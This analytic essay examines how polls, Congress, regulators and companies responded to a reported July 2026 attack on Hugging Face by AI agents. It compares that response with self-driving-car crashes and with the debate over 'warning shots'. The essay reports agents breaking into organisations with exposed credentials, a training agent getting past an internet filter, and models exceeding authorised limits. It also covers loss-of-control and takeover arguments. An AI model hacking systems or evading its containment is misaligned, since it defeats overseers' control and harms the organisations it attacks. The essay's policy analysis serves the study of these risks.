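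People may have learned from the election campaign what members of their party were supposed to think. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI would cause the end of humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. An attack by AI agents should have alarmed both groups to some degree, so the split looks more like the result of politics, particularly as President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". This is uncertain because the surveys were three years apart, and YouGov had already measured a rise in the same concern in 2025, before any of these incidents. Politico's poll showed much less division, with 17% on both the left and the right saying that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

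The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47%, according to Gallup figures in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*. These are only two data points, so they don't show how much of the rise came after July.

To separate these causes, pollsters would need polls from every week or two from June onwards, so they could match any jump to a date. They could also compare people who had heard of the Hugging Face attack with similar people who hadn't. The published figures show only that AI became a more important political issue in the autumn of 2026, mostly after August, and that support for regulation grew modestly from a high level. The incidents probably contributed, but the polls don't show how much.

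### Bills before and after the attack

Politicians reacted faster than the polls moved. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would require the most powerful AI systems to have a "kill switch", a technical means of shutting them down, which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use.

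Other important proposals came before the attack. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the main ones. The table shows them alongside the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event or measure | What it covers | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | FRONTIER Act | Safety assessments, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Bill, under revision |
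| 6 July | Illinois SB 315 | State AI law | Signed |
| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | | |
| 23 July | House kill-switch bill | Ability to shut models down | Bill |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release of superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced development | Bill |
| 29 September | White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| 3 November | More than 40 ballot measures | Construction of data centres | Passed |

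The FRONTIER Act is the most comprehensive of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers of the most capable models, known as "frontier" models, to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including its use inside the company that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, so a law that covered only public releases would not have applied to them.

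Kingdon described this pattern, in which an event gives new force to existing proposals. The pattern also makes it harder to claim that the attack produced the legislation. Illinois signed its law five days before the attack began. California passed AI laws in September, but other states were already legislating, so the date alone doesn't show that its lawmakers were responding to the agents.

Some proposals are easier to connect with the incidents because they deal with hacking by agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would both let victims sue the developers and operators of agents over such attacks. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write rules for the secure use of agents. If Congress passed the liability bills, companies would have a reason to restrict their agents even after the public had forgotten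 the Hugging Face incident.

Most of these measures would not directly take away any of an AI system's permissions. A kill switch lets someone stop a system after it has gone wrong, but until then the system can do whatever it could do before. The AI AGENT Act, part of a plan Senator Mark Warner published in July, would extend what agents may do, since verified agents could gain access to major online platforms on behalf of consumers. As with the gun laws that followed mass shootings, a surge in legislation does not reliably indicate whether restrictions will tighten or loosen.

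### Why Congress did not act before the election

By mid-September, no bill had enough support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Republican leaders who doubted that Congress needed to act. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Democrats were divided over the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

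John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a narrower bill. It would also require a kill switch, but companies, rather than the government, would control it. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections would be "impossible".

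Public attention rose in September and October, but the House was in recess until November, so opponents of a new law did not have to stall it.

The White House offered an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety principles that included internal controls and outside auditors. The agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores the principles, but it may still have some effect, because an auditor can discover a problem that managers have overlooked. NASA made stronger promises after Challenger, and those still eroded. Some AI developers also paused parts of their work without a government order.

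Australia's government opened an investigation instead. *大型科技公司不应单方面决定公众将承担哪些人工智能风险*, an opinion article in The Business Times by a former UNESCO official, mentions it as the one exception to her complaint that agents had broken into companies and even government bodies without consequences. An investigation doesn't restrict anyone by itself, but it could be more useful than a hurried law if it establishes what went wrong, although Australia has little power over how American companies run tests in the United States.

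### The midterm elections

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a House majority of at least 259 to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had strongly influenced more than half of voters. Crowell & Moring cite 56% as the share who called them a crucial or major factor.

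The exit poll does not isolate voters' views on rogue agents, because it asked about AI and data centres together. A voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. Voters asked about a topic as they leave a polling station may also exaggerate how much it influenced them. The Business Times article attributes the victory of the Democrats, who were out of power, partly to the cost of living, the war with Iran and corruption.

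The ballot measures are clearer evidence of what people would restrict. Voters approved more than 40 that limited data centres. These rules are binding and will outlast the campaign, so there does seem to have been a reset on data centres. But they don't affect what an agent may do once a company has found somewhere to run it. In October's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters and 43% of Republicans had supported limits on building data centres, and people would complain about noise and power bills even if no agent had ever misbehaved.

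Part of the explanation may be that voters acted on what was within their reach, as Congress did after Columbine. A county can refuse planning permission for a building, but it can't supervise a test at OpenAI. People who are worried about AI for any reason may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of the industry on their ballot.

### What the election changed in Congress

By 4 December, Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a growing number of bills and drafts but no agreement on which ideas should go into a final law. Legislators had not decided whether federal rules should replace state ones, or whether to create a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel because it would take work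 from their own committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

The incidents appear to have influenced the content of the proposals already. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that were less strict. The new version would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A stronger bill could therefore lose the Republican support that made the original look able to pass.

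In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its members plan to help write bills, respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, and advise Congress on the cause. This would meet a need, but a caucus is a voluntary group of legislators. Unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, it has no permanent investigators and can't compel a company to hand over its records.

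People who want restrictions are also better organised than they were in July. A new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign worth at least a million dollars to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. An organisation of business leaders called for compulsory incident reports and for government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Poliquin expected better preparation to help the gun-control movement after later shootings, and it may help these groups too if there is another attack.

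Even the urgency of early December had more than one source. The Associated Press connects it partly with hearings about Nvidia's chief executive and whether a personal scandal had put advanced chips within China's reach. That dispute is about exports. Lawmakers were trying to add stricter chip rules to a defence bill, and these may well become law before any limits on AI agents, but they would not restrict what agents may do.

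The largest obstacle is President Trump, who has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even if Trump were willing to sign, they would need four Senate Republicans, because it takes 60 senators to bring most bills to a vote. Some Republicans have supported kill switches, liability for developers and slower development, which makes a narrow law conceivable. A broad law would probably require Trump's agreement or an incident that frightened his party much more than the attack on Hugging Face did.

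## Whether AI systems lose permissions after an incident

Congress had not restricted AI agents by early December 2026, but agents can lose permissions without a new law. A regulator can suspend a permit, and a company can withdraw a product or go back to approving each action. Regulators and companies both took steps like these after two crashes involving self-driving cars, which have a longer public record than AI agents.

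After an incident, the people in charge of a system may remove a permission it already had, delay one they had planned to grant, or monitor the system more closely without changing its permissions. Only removal reverses autonomy creep, though delay slows it. Monitoring can make a system safer, but it can also speed up the creep, because people who can see what a system is doing may be willing to let it do more.

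### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel in case the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The Board described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

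Uber stopped its tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there, and Uber let its California permit lapse at the end of the month. In December, nine months after the crash, its cars began driving themselves on public roads in Pittsburgh again. Each car carried two employees and at first drove only at low speeds, in daylight and good weather. California issued Uber a new permit in February 2020. Ten months later, Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

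Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests on public roads, but the crash did not stop the wider industry from gaining permissions. On 2 April, two weeks after Herzberg's death, California began letting companies apply to test cars with no driver, under rules officials had approved in February. That December, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened a paid ride service near Phoenix, in the state where Herzberg had died.

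### The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service

Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, lost more after a crash that killed nobody. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the two permits that let Cruise test its cars without a driver and offer them to the public. The department said it did this mainly because the cars were not safe enough and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The department said Cruise had not at first shown officials the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide,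 although California's order did not apply in other states.

Cruise's cars returned to some cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. In December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise never resumed carrying the public in driverless cars. The suspension contributed to this by taking away Cruise's main service while a competitor kept growing, but Cruise had also been losing large sums before the crash.

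The competitor, Waymo, kept its permits. Five months after the crash, California let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles and more of the area south of San Francisco. Waymo reports that it provided about 10,000 rides a week in 2023, over 100,000 by August 2024, and over 400,000 in six metropolitan areas by February 2026.

Regulators removed permissions from the company that had the accident and continued to grant them to others. People in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues tended to hold one algorithm's failure against other algorithms, but California's regulators judged Cruise and Waymo separately. That was defensible, because the two companies used different software and the complaint about misleading officials concerned only Cruise. As a result, an accident could put a company out of business while the number of cars driving without a human kept rising.

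### Fear of riding in a self-driving car

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers how they feel about riding in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Share who were afraid | Nearest crash |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | One month after Tempe |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Three months after Cruise's crash |
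| Early 2025 | 61% | |

Fear rose by 10 points after Tempe and had hardly fallen by the following year. This is consistent with a reset, though some of the rise may have been a return to normal after one low reading, since the late 2017 figure was 15 points below the one from earlier that year. The later surveys also reported "unsure" as a separate answer, so comparing them with the surveys up to 2019 is risky.

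Public fear was a poor guide to what regulators and companies did. Fear did not rise after Cruise's crash, and the largest recent increase, from 55% to 68%, had come earlier. Yet Cruise lost its driverless service permanently, while Uber resumed testing within nine months of a death that had apparently frightened many more people.

Fear among drivers was also a poor guide to how many people would ride. Waymo was expanding quickly in 2025 even though 61% of drivers were afraid. A ride service needs only a regulator's consent and enough willing customers. Waymo gave 400,000 rides a week, and even if each had carried a different person, only about one American in 850 would have ridden that week.

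### Fewer companies planning to do without human review

There are no permits to count for AI agents, so the evidence on what companies allow comes mainly from surveys. The most useful are by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In June, July and August 2026, it asked whether a company would let an agent put a change to code or systems into production (the live version that customers or staff rely on) if the change had passed automated tests but no person had reviewed it.

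Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations had autonomous agents said they already allowed the agents to make some production changes or were preparing to within a year. By August, this had fallen to 56%, and the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

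The samples were small. The July survey covered 108 companies, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), and the August survey had 140 respondents, about one in six of whom had no autonomous agents. The two surveys also sampled different people, drawn from VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

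Plumb also reports that the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a product that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways that VentureBeat did not measure. Those differences could also explain part of the fall in willingness to skip human review.

Another problem with the combined figure is that it adds companies that only plan to allow something to companies that already do. Suppose that 40 companies in 100 let agents make unreviewed changes and another 35 plan to, for a total of 75. If 19 of the planners change their minds, the total falls to 56, although no agent has lost a permission. The total would also fall to 56 if 19 of the companies that already allowed unreviewed changes went back to human review, and their agents would then have lost a permission.

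The June survey helps separate these possibilities. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 companies that answered before the attack on Hugging Face, and VentureBeat reported the two answers separately. The table compares those answers with Plumb's figures for everyone who answered in August, including people at companies without autonomous agents.

| Unreviewed changes by agents | June | August |
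|---|---|---|
| Already allowed for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Preparing to allow within 12 months | 33% | 20% |
| Ruled out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
| Other answers, including no autonomous agents | 11% | 18% |

If these had been random samples, the margin of error on each change would be about 10 points. The fall in companies preparing to drop human review and the rise in companies ruling it out are both larger than that. The share of companies that already allowed it fell by 7 points, which could easily be chance. That fall may also partly reflect that more August respondents were at companies with no such agents. The surveys are decent evidence that companies delayed giving agents this permission, but weak evidence that they took it away.

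### Did the July attack cause the change?

VentureBeat's articles date the surveys only by month, so some or all of the July respondents may have answered before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. July would then be a second measurement from before the disclosure. If the 11% who gave other answers in June had no autonomous agents, about 74% of the rest allowed unreviewed changes or were preparing to, almost the same as July's 75%. This makes it less likely that the July figure was a fluke.

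The timing fits the attack, but Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause. Failures of companies' own agents could also have made them more cautious, even without news of the attack. Among companies that test agents before release, the share that had an agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers was 50% in June, 49% in July and 61% in August.

In July, though, VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* had reported the opposite relationship. Companies with such failures were the most likely to be removing people from the process. VentureBeat interprets this as failure speeding up autonomy. A simpler explanation is that companies that give agents more freedom have more chances to see them fail, so the autonomy may have led to the failures.

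Spending plans changed much less than attitudes to human review. In July, 31% of respondents named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most, and 30% did in August. If many companies had just decided to keep people checking every change, they might have been expected to plan for more reviewers. They may have expected to manage with existing staff, or they may have stated an intention they had not yet thought through. VentureBeat has not published a later wave that would show whether the intention lasted.

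### Surveys that seem to show the opposite

Surveys published between August and November give the impression that companies were handing over more control than ever. The best known is in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (October). Others appear in Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (August 2026) and Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (November). Each includes comments from a company that sells something related to the result.

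| Company and what it sells | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caylent: services for running software on Amazon's cloud | 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada | 59.5% already ran agents autonomously in production |
| Illumio: software for containing intruders in a network | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 70% let AI take actions that had needed human approval a year earlier |
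| Avanade: IT consulting | 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI, said it could act without routine review or without approval |

A company's commercial interest can affect which questions it asks in a survey, though it doesn't make the answers false. Illumio promotes microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones so that an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the others. It therefore benefits from a finding that agents have more access than anyone can supervise. Caylent benefits if autonomous agents seem normal, and its headline figure of 98% counts everyone who could name some condition under which they would accept such agents, even if nobody has met that condition.

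Avanade's figures combine AI that can "act within defined rules without routine review" with AI that can complete a whole process without human approval. A program that sends a reminder when an invoice is late would meet the first description. The survey also covered robotic process automation, which repeats fixed steps on a computer and was common long before AI agents. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many agents can make important decisions unsupervised.

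The 70% in the October survey is more relevant because it concerns actions that people used to approve. It is good evidence of autonomy creep over a year, but it cannot show what happened after July because it compares only the beginning and end of that year. Suppose a company let its agents take 10 kinds of action without approval in October 2025 and 50 by June 2026, then cut the number to 30 after the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2026, it could still truthfully say that its agents could do things that had needed approval a year before. All of the 70% could therefore have tightened their rules in August and still given the same answer.

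As with the opinion polls, only a question asked both before and after July could show a change of direction, and few business surveys repeat their questions. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026) describes one exception, the software company Confluent's annual survey of IT leaders, in which the share with agents in production rose from 29% to 32%. Both readings came before July, so the next edition will be the first that could show an effect. Fortune (2025) reports another possible baseline, a July 2025 survey in which 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks.

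Comparisons between different surveys are unreliable. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), published nine days before the attack began, found that 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not act on it. The October survey put different questions to different groups, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. Cloud Security Alliance reports that in current practice only 14% of security professionals let AI fix security problems with no person involved. The October survey covered what organisations would accept, and about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system unchecked.

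Reports of a retreat call for the same caution. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), published in September, attributes companies' limits on agents to fear that the agents will go rogue, and opens with the Hugging Face attack as an example. Its main figures come from a report that Infosys and HfS Research published earlier in the year. Almost 60% of the 500 companies in that report said their most advanced agents did only simple, rule-based work. If those agents never had much freedom, the attack cannot be the reason they were limited to such work.

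### Agents that companies switched off

Companies sometimes remove an agent's permissions entirely. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes a survey for Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses. Of more than 2,500 respondents, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an agent that dealt with customers, most commonly because they worried about exposing customers' data. The survey took place before July, and the companies were responding to their own problems rather than to well-known attacks on others.

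It is hard to tell how much autonomy these companies took away permanently, because "rolled back" could mean briefly returning to an earlier version, and a company that withdraws one agent can give the next one more to do. Nearly all the respondents (98%) were increasing their investment in AI, so most were presumably planning to try again.

The companies with the most mature controls had withdrawn agents more often (81%). Sinch says this is because they notice failures sooner. If so, monitoring can lead companies to withdraw agents by revealing their faults. Even after noticing a fault, many companies would struggle to switch the agent off. In ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, about half of some 380 security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected that an agent did something unauthorised in the past year, but only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began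 to misbehave.

Amazon reportedly brought back human approval after its shopping site went down for six hours in March 2026. Five days later, according to *AI's Announcement Problem* in Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter, the company told junior and mid-level engineers that a senior colleague had to approve any code change made with AI. That would be a real removal of autonomy, although the newsletter is a second-hand source and does not say how long the rule lasted. An approval step also depends on the approver's judgment. The newsletter describes a developer who approved an agent's command in February, believing it would clean up duplicates. It deleted his entire system, including records of work by 100,000 students, which Amazon's support staff took a day to recover.

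After the July attack by AI agents, companies seem to have asked more questions about their own agents but kept using them. ITWeb interviewed people in South Africa's technology industry, most of whom worked for security companies. Anna Collard of KnowBe4 Africa said that "nobody I speak to is cancelling agent programmes", but that boards now wanted to know what an agent could reach and whether anyone was watching it as it worked. Richard Ford of Integrity360 said that customers who had seen headlines about Hugging Face were asking to have AI agents attack their systems to find weaknesses.

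Some of the precautions these people recommended would remove access. Ford wanted companies to block agents' internet traffic at the network level and to issue passwords and keys that expire within hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had used 14 credentials they found exposed online, which would not have worked if they had expired. But Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better and rarely reach that point.

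### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The developers whose agents caused the incidents went further than most of their customers. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two interruptions to reinforcement learning, training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes pauses in the company's testing and training.

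OpenAI stopped much more in September. An agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates this to 20 September and reports that OpenAI ended the training run, then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with the agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

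| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Delay |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Delay |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking tests, and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Temporary removal |
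| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards | Removal, with a condition for ending it |
| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Delay |

The August pauses in training were short and held back future models without reducing what existing ones could do. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. These limits restrict what people may ask the model to do, not how long it may work without approval.

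September's pause was broader, and it is the clearest example in 2026 of a developer removing an AI system's permissions. A model that cannot use tools cannot send requests to other computers, so it cannot break into them. The agent had got past the filter only 23 days after the large training run restarted, and OpenAI reacted more strongly than it had in August. The American aviation regulator likewise reacted more strongly to the second 737 MAX crash than to the first. OpenAI set the condition for ending the pause and will judge for itself when it has met it, whereas a regulator decided whether Uber and Cruise could have their permits back.

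### Approval settings before and after July

Most of these pauses applied to models that the developers were training or testing. In the same weeks, agents already in use were gaining permissions. For example, Anthropic switched to the automated check in Claude Code two weeks after it disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. The switch counts as monitoring because software monitors the agent more closely, while the agent has to ask a person less often.

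The best evidence on users themselves would be the settings they chose, such as the standing rules that let Claude Code run broad types of command. The share of users with such rules was still growing in June, when Anthropic's figures end. Slower growth after 16 July would suggest that news of the attack had made people more careful, and a drop in the share would mean that some had deleted their rules. Figures from after the change of default in August will be harder to interpret, because many people stopped seeing the prompts that had led them to write such rules.

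Salt Security, which sells protection for the connections between programs, checked its customers' systems before and after the attack for software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The share of customer environments containing such software rose from 16.7% in January 2026 to 22% in August. Two measurements could have missed a brief drop in late July, and they don't show whether a person approves the use of the connected tools. But if companies disconnected their agents after the attack, too few did so, or too briefly, to cancel the growth since January.

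## The dispute over whether AI warning shots will work

A **warning shot** is an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger and that could prompt them to act. OpenAI itself used the term for the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether such incidents would change anything. Many of them want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. That is a much more demanding standard for success than restricting what today's agents may do.

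### Whether anyone will recognise a warning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks that people who are waiting for a warning shot will never see one. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), he argues that people infer that an event was a warning shot rather than observing it directly. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so anyone who wants to can call the event a minor bug. Which description people choose depends on what they already believed, so someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has only agreed to do so once something convinces them.

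Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, fans set Sydney's words to music, and when a later model could imitate the persona, hardly anyone was surprised. Gwern expects early attempts at deception or escape to look just as harmless, because weak systems will be bad at them.

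The reaction to the July attack supports much of this. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) describes replies its writer received on Bluesky. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said agents have no intentions of their own, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. Someone could accept every reported fact about the attack and still hold either of the last two views.

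Gwern's stronger claim, that there will be no warning shots at all, has held up less well, since officials clearly didn't treat the attack as a minor bug. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) reports that on 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. On the same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the attack "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that the company preserve all relevant data.

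People can also avoid the circularity by saying in advance what would change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, but would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

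That is a tenfold increase in the odds, the same as in the earlier Bayesian example, where one failure raised an observer's estimate from 10% to 53%. Two people could therefore give an incident the same weight, yet afterwards one would think disaster more likely than not while the other still thought it very unlikely.

### Preparing people to interpret an incident

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that incidents move only people who already have a framework for understanding them. In her view, an effective warning shot must be quickly recognisable as something people already knew would mean danger, and it must suggest what to do next.

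Otherwise, she expects confusion. In her hypothetical, an AI system that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. Much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause.

Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT. She knew the academic arguments about whether a machine could master human language, so she understood at once what a fluent chatbot implied, and she left her job in another field to campaign. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes a similar conversion after the July attack. Its writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, had known the arguments about AI risk since 2022 and put the chance of doom at 5–15% without really believing it. After the attack,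 the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds. This is only one person's account, but it is what Elmore's theory predicts.

The attorneys general are harder for her to explain, because nothing suggests that they shared PauseAI's view of AI. They seem to have acted on a more familiar idea, that a company had been careless with a dangerous product and should answer for it. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its data, but they didn't demand limits on what agents may do. So people who haven't thought about AI may still respond to an incident, but they will probably ask for what they would ask of any other careless company.

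### Disasters caused by weaker systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that even a large and well-understood disaster would produce the response they want. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online resources, they argue that a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that humans could stop, so any disaster that people survive and learn from will come from a much weaker system. They expect people to blame that system's particular faults or whoever misused it. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI, for example, AI companies might say that they needed to hurry and build better AI to defend against pandemics.

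Their main precedent is COVID-19, which Soares (2022) had already used in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Scientists disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Soares thinks the possibility alone should have led governments to ban the riskiest "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more lethal or more contagious. Few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it, yet there is no global ban. Restricting AI would be far harder because so many companies expect to profit from it.

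*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* rejects this comparison and argues that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would provoke a crackdown. One difference is that many people experienced COVID as a natural disaster, with no company to blame. Commenters on Soares's article also listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and asteroids. Governments acted on Y2K and asteroids before any catastrophe. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

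The July attack gives each side some support. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, and a bill to ban it followed in September, so some politicians drew a conclusion that went well beyond the agents involved. But Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that if a weak system's failure ever led to action against superintelligence, it would be because people were already worried about it.

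Their argument is much weaker when used to predict that today's agents will face no limits. The systems that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 belong to the same generation as the ones businesses are giving permissions to, so people who blamed the systems behind the break-ins would be blaming the right ones.

### Lesser incidents and public statements

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks waiting for a catastrophe is grim and unnecessary. He has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, without any mass deaths. In his view, most people would care about the danger if they were paying attention and understood it. Smaller incidents such as the July attack can draw their attention, and so can deliberate efforts such as the Statement on AI Risk, a 2023 warning about extinction that many researchers and AI executives signed.

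Krueger also thinks comparisons with past disasters are misleading, because politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating without risking their own lives, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

The 2026 polls offer Krueger some support, since AI became a more important political issue mainly in the months when researchers and executives were publicly warning about it. But a quarter of voters already thought extinction likely before the attack and still ranked other issues higher, so understanding the danger isn't always enough. The nuclear comparison is also awkward for his argument. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament after the Second World War but disagreed about the details, and the two countries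 went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that people seldom wait for a single alarm before escaping danger, even in fires. More often, evidence accumulates, people discuss it with growing urgency, and a few brave people say early on that there is a problem. If she is right, no single incident has to persuade everybody, and the July attack could matter a good deal without changing policy by itself.

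### Incidents as technical evidence

Some people think persuading the public is the wrong goal. Aviation became safer because investigators studied each crash in detail, and there was already political will to make flying safe. An AI failure can similarly give engineers a real case to reproduce and guard against, whether or not it frightens anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI companies can't yet learn from accidents in this way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire near a leaky coolant line, where a moving door had worn away the insulation. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers train their models instead of designing them piece by piece. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside.

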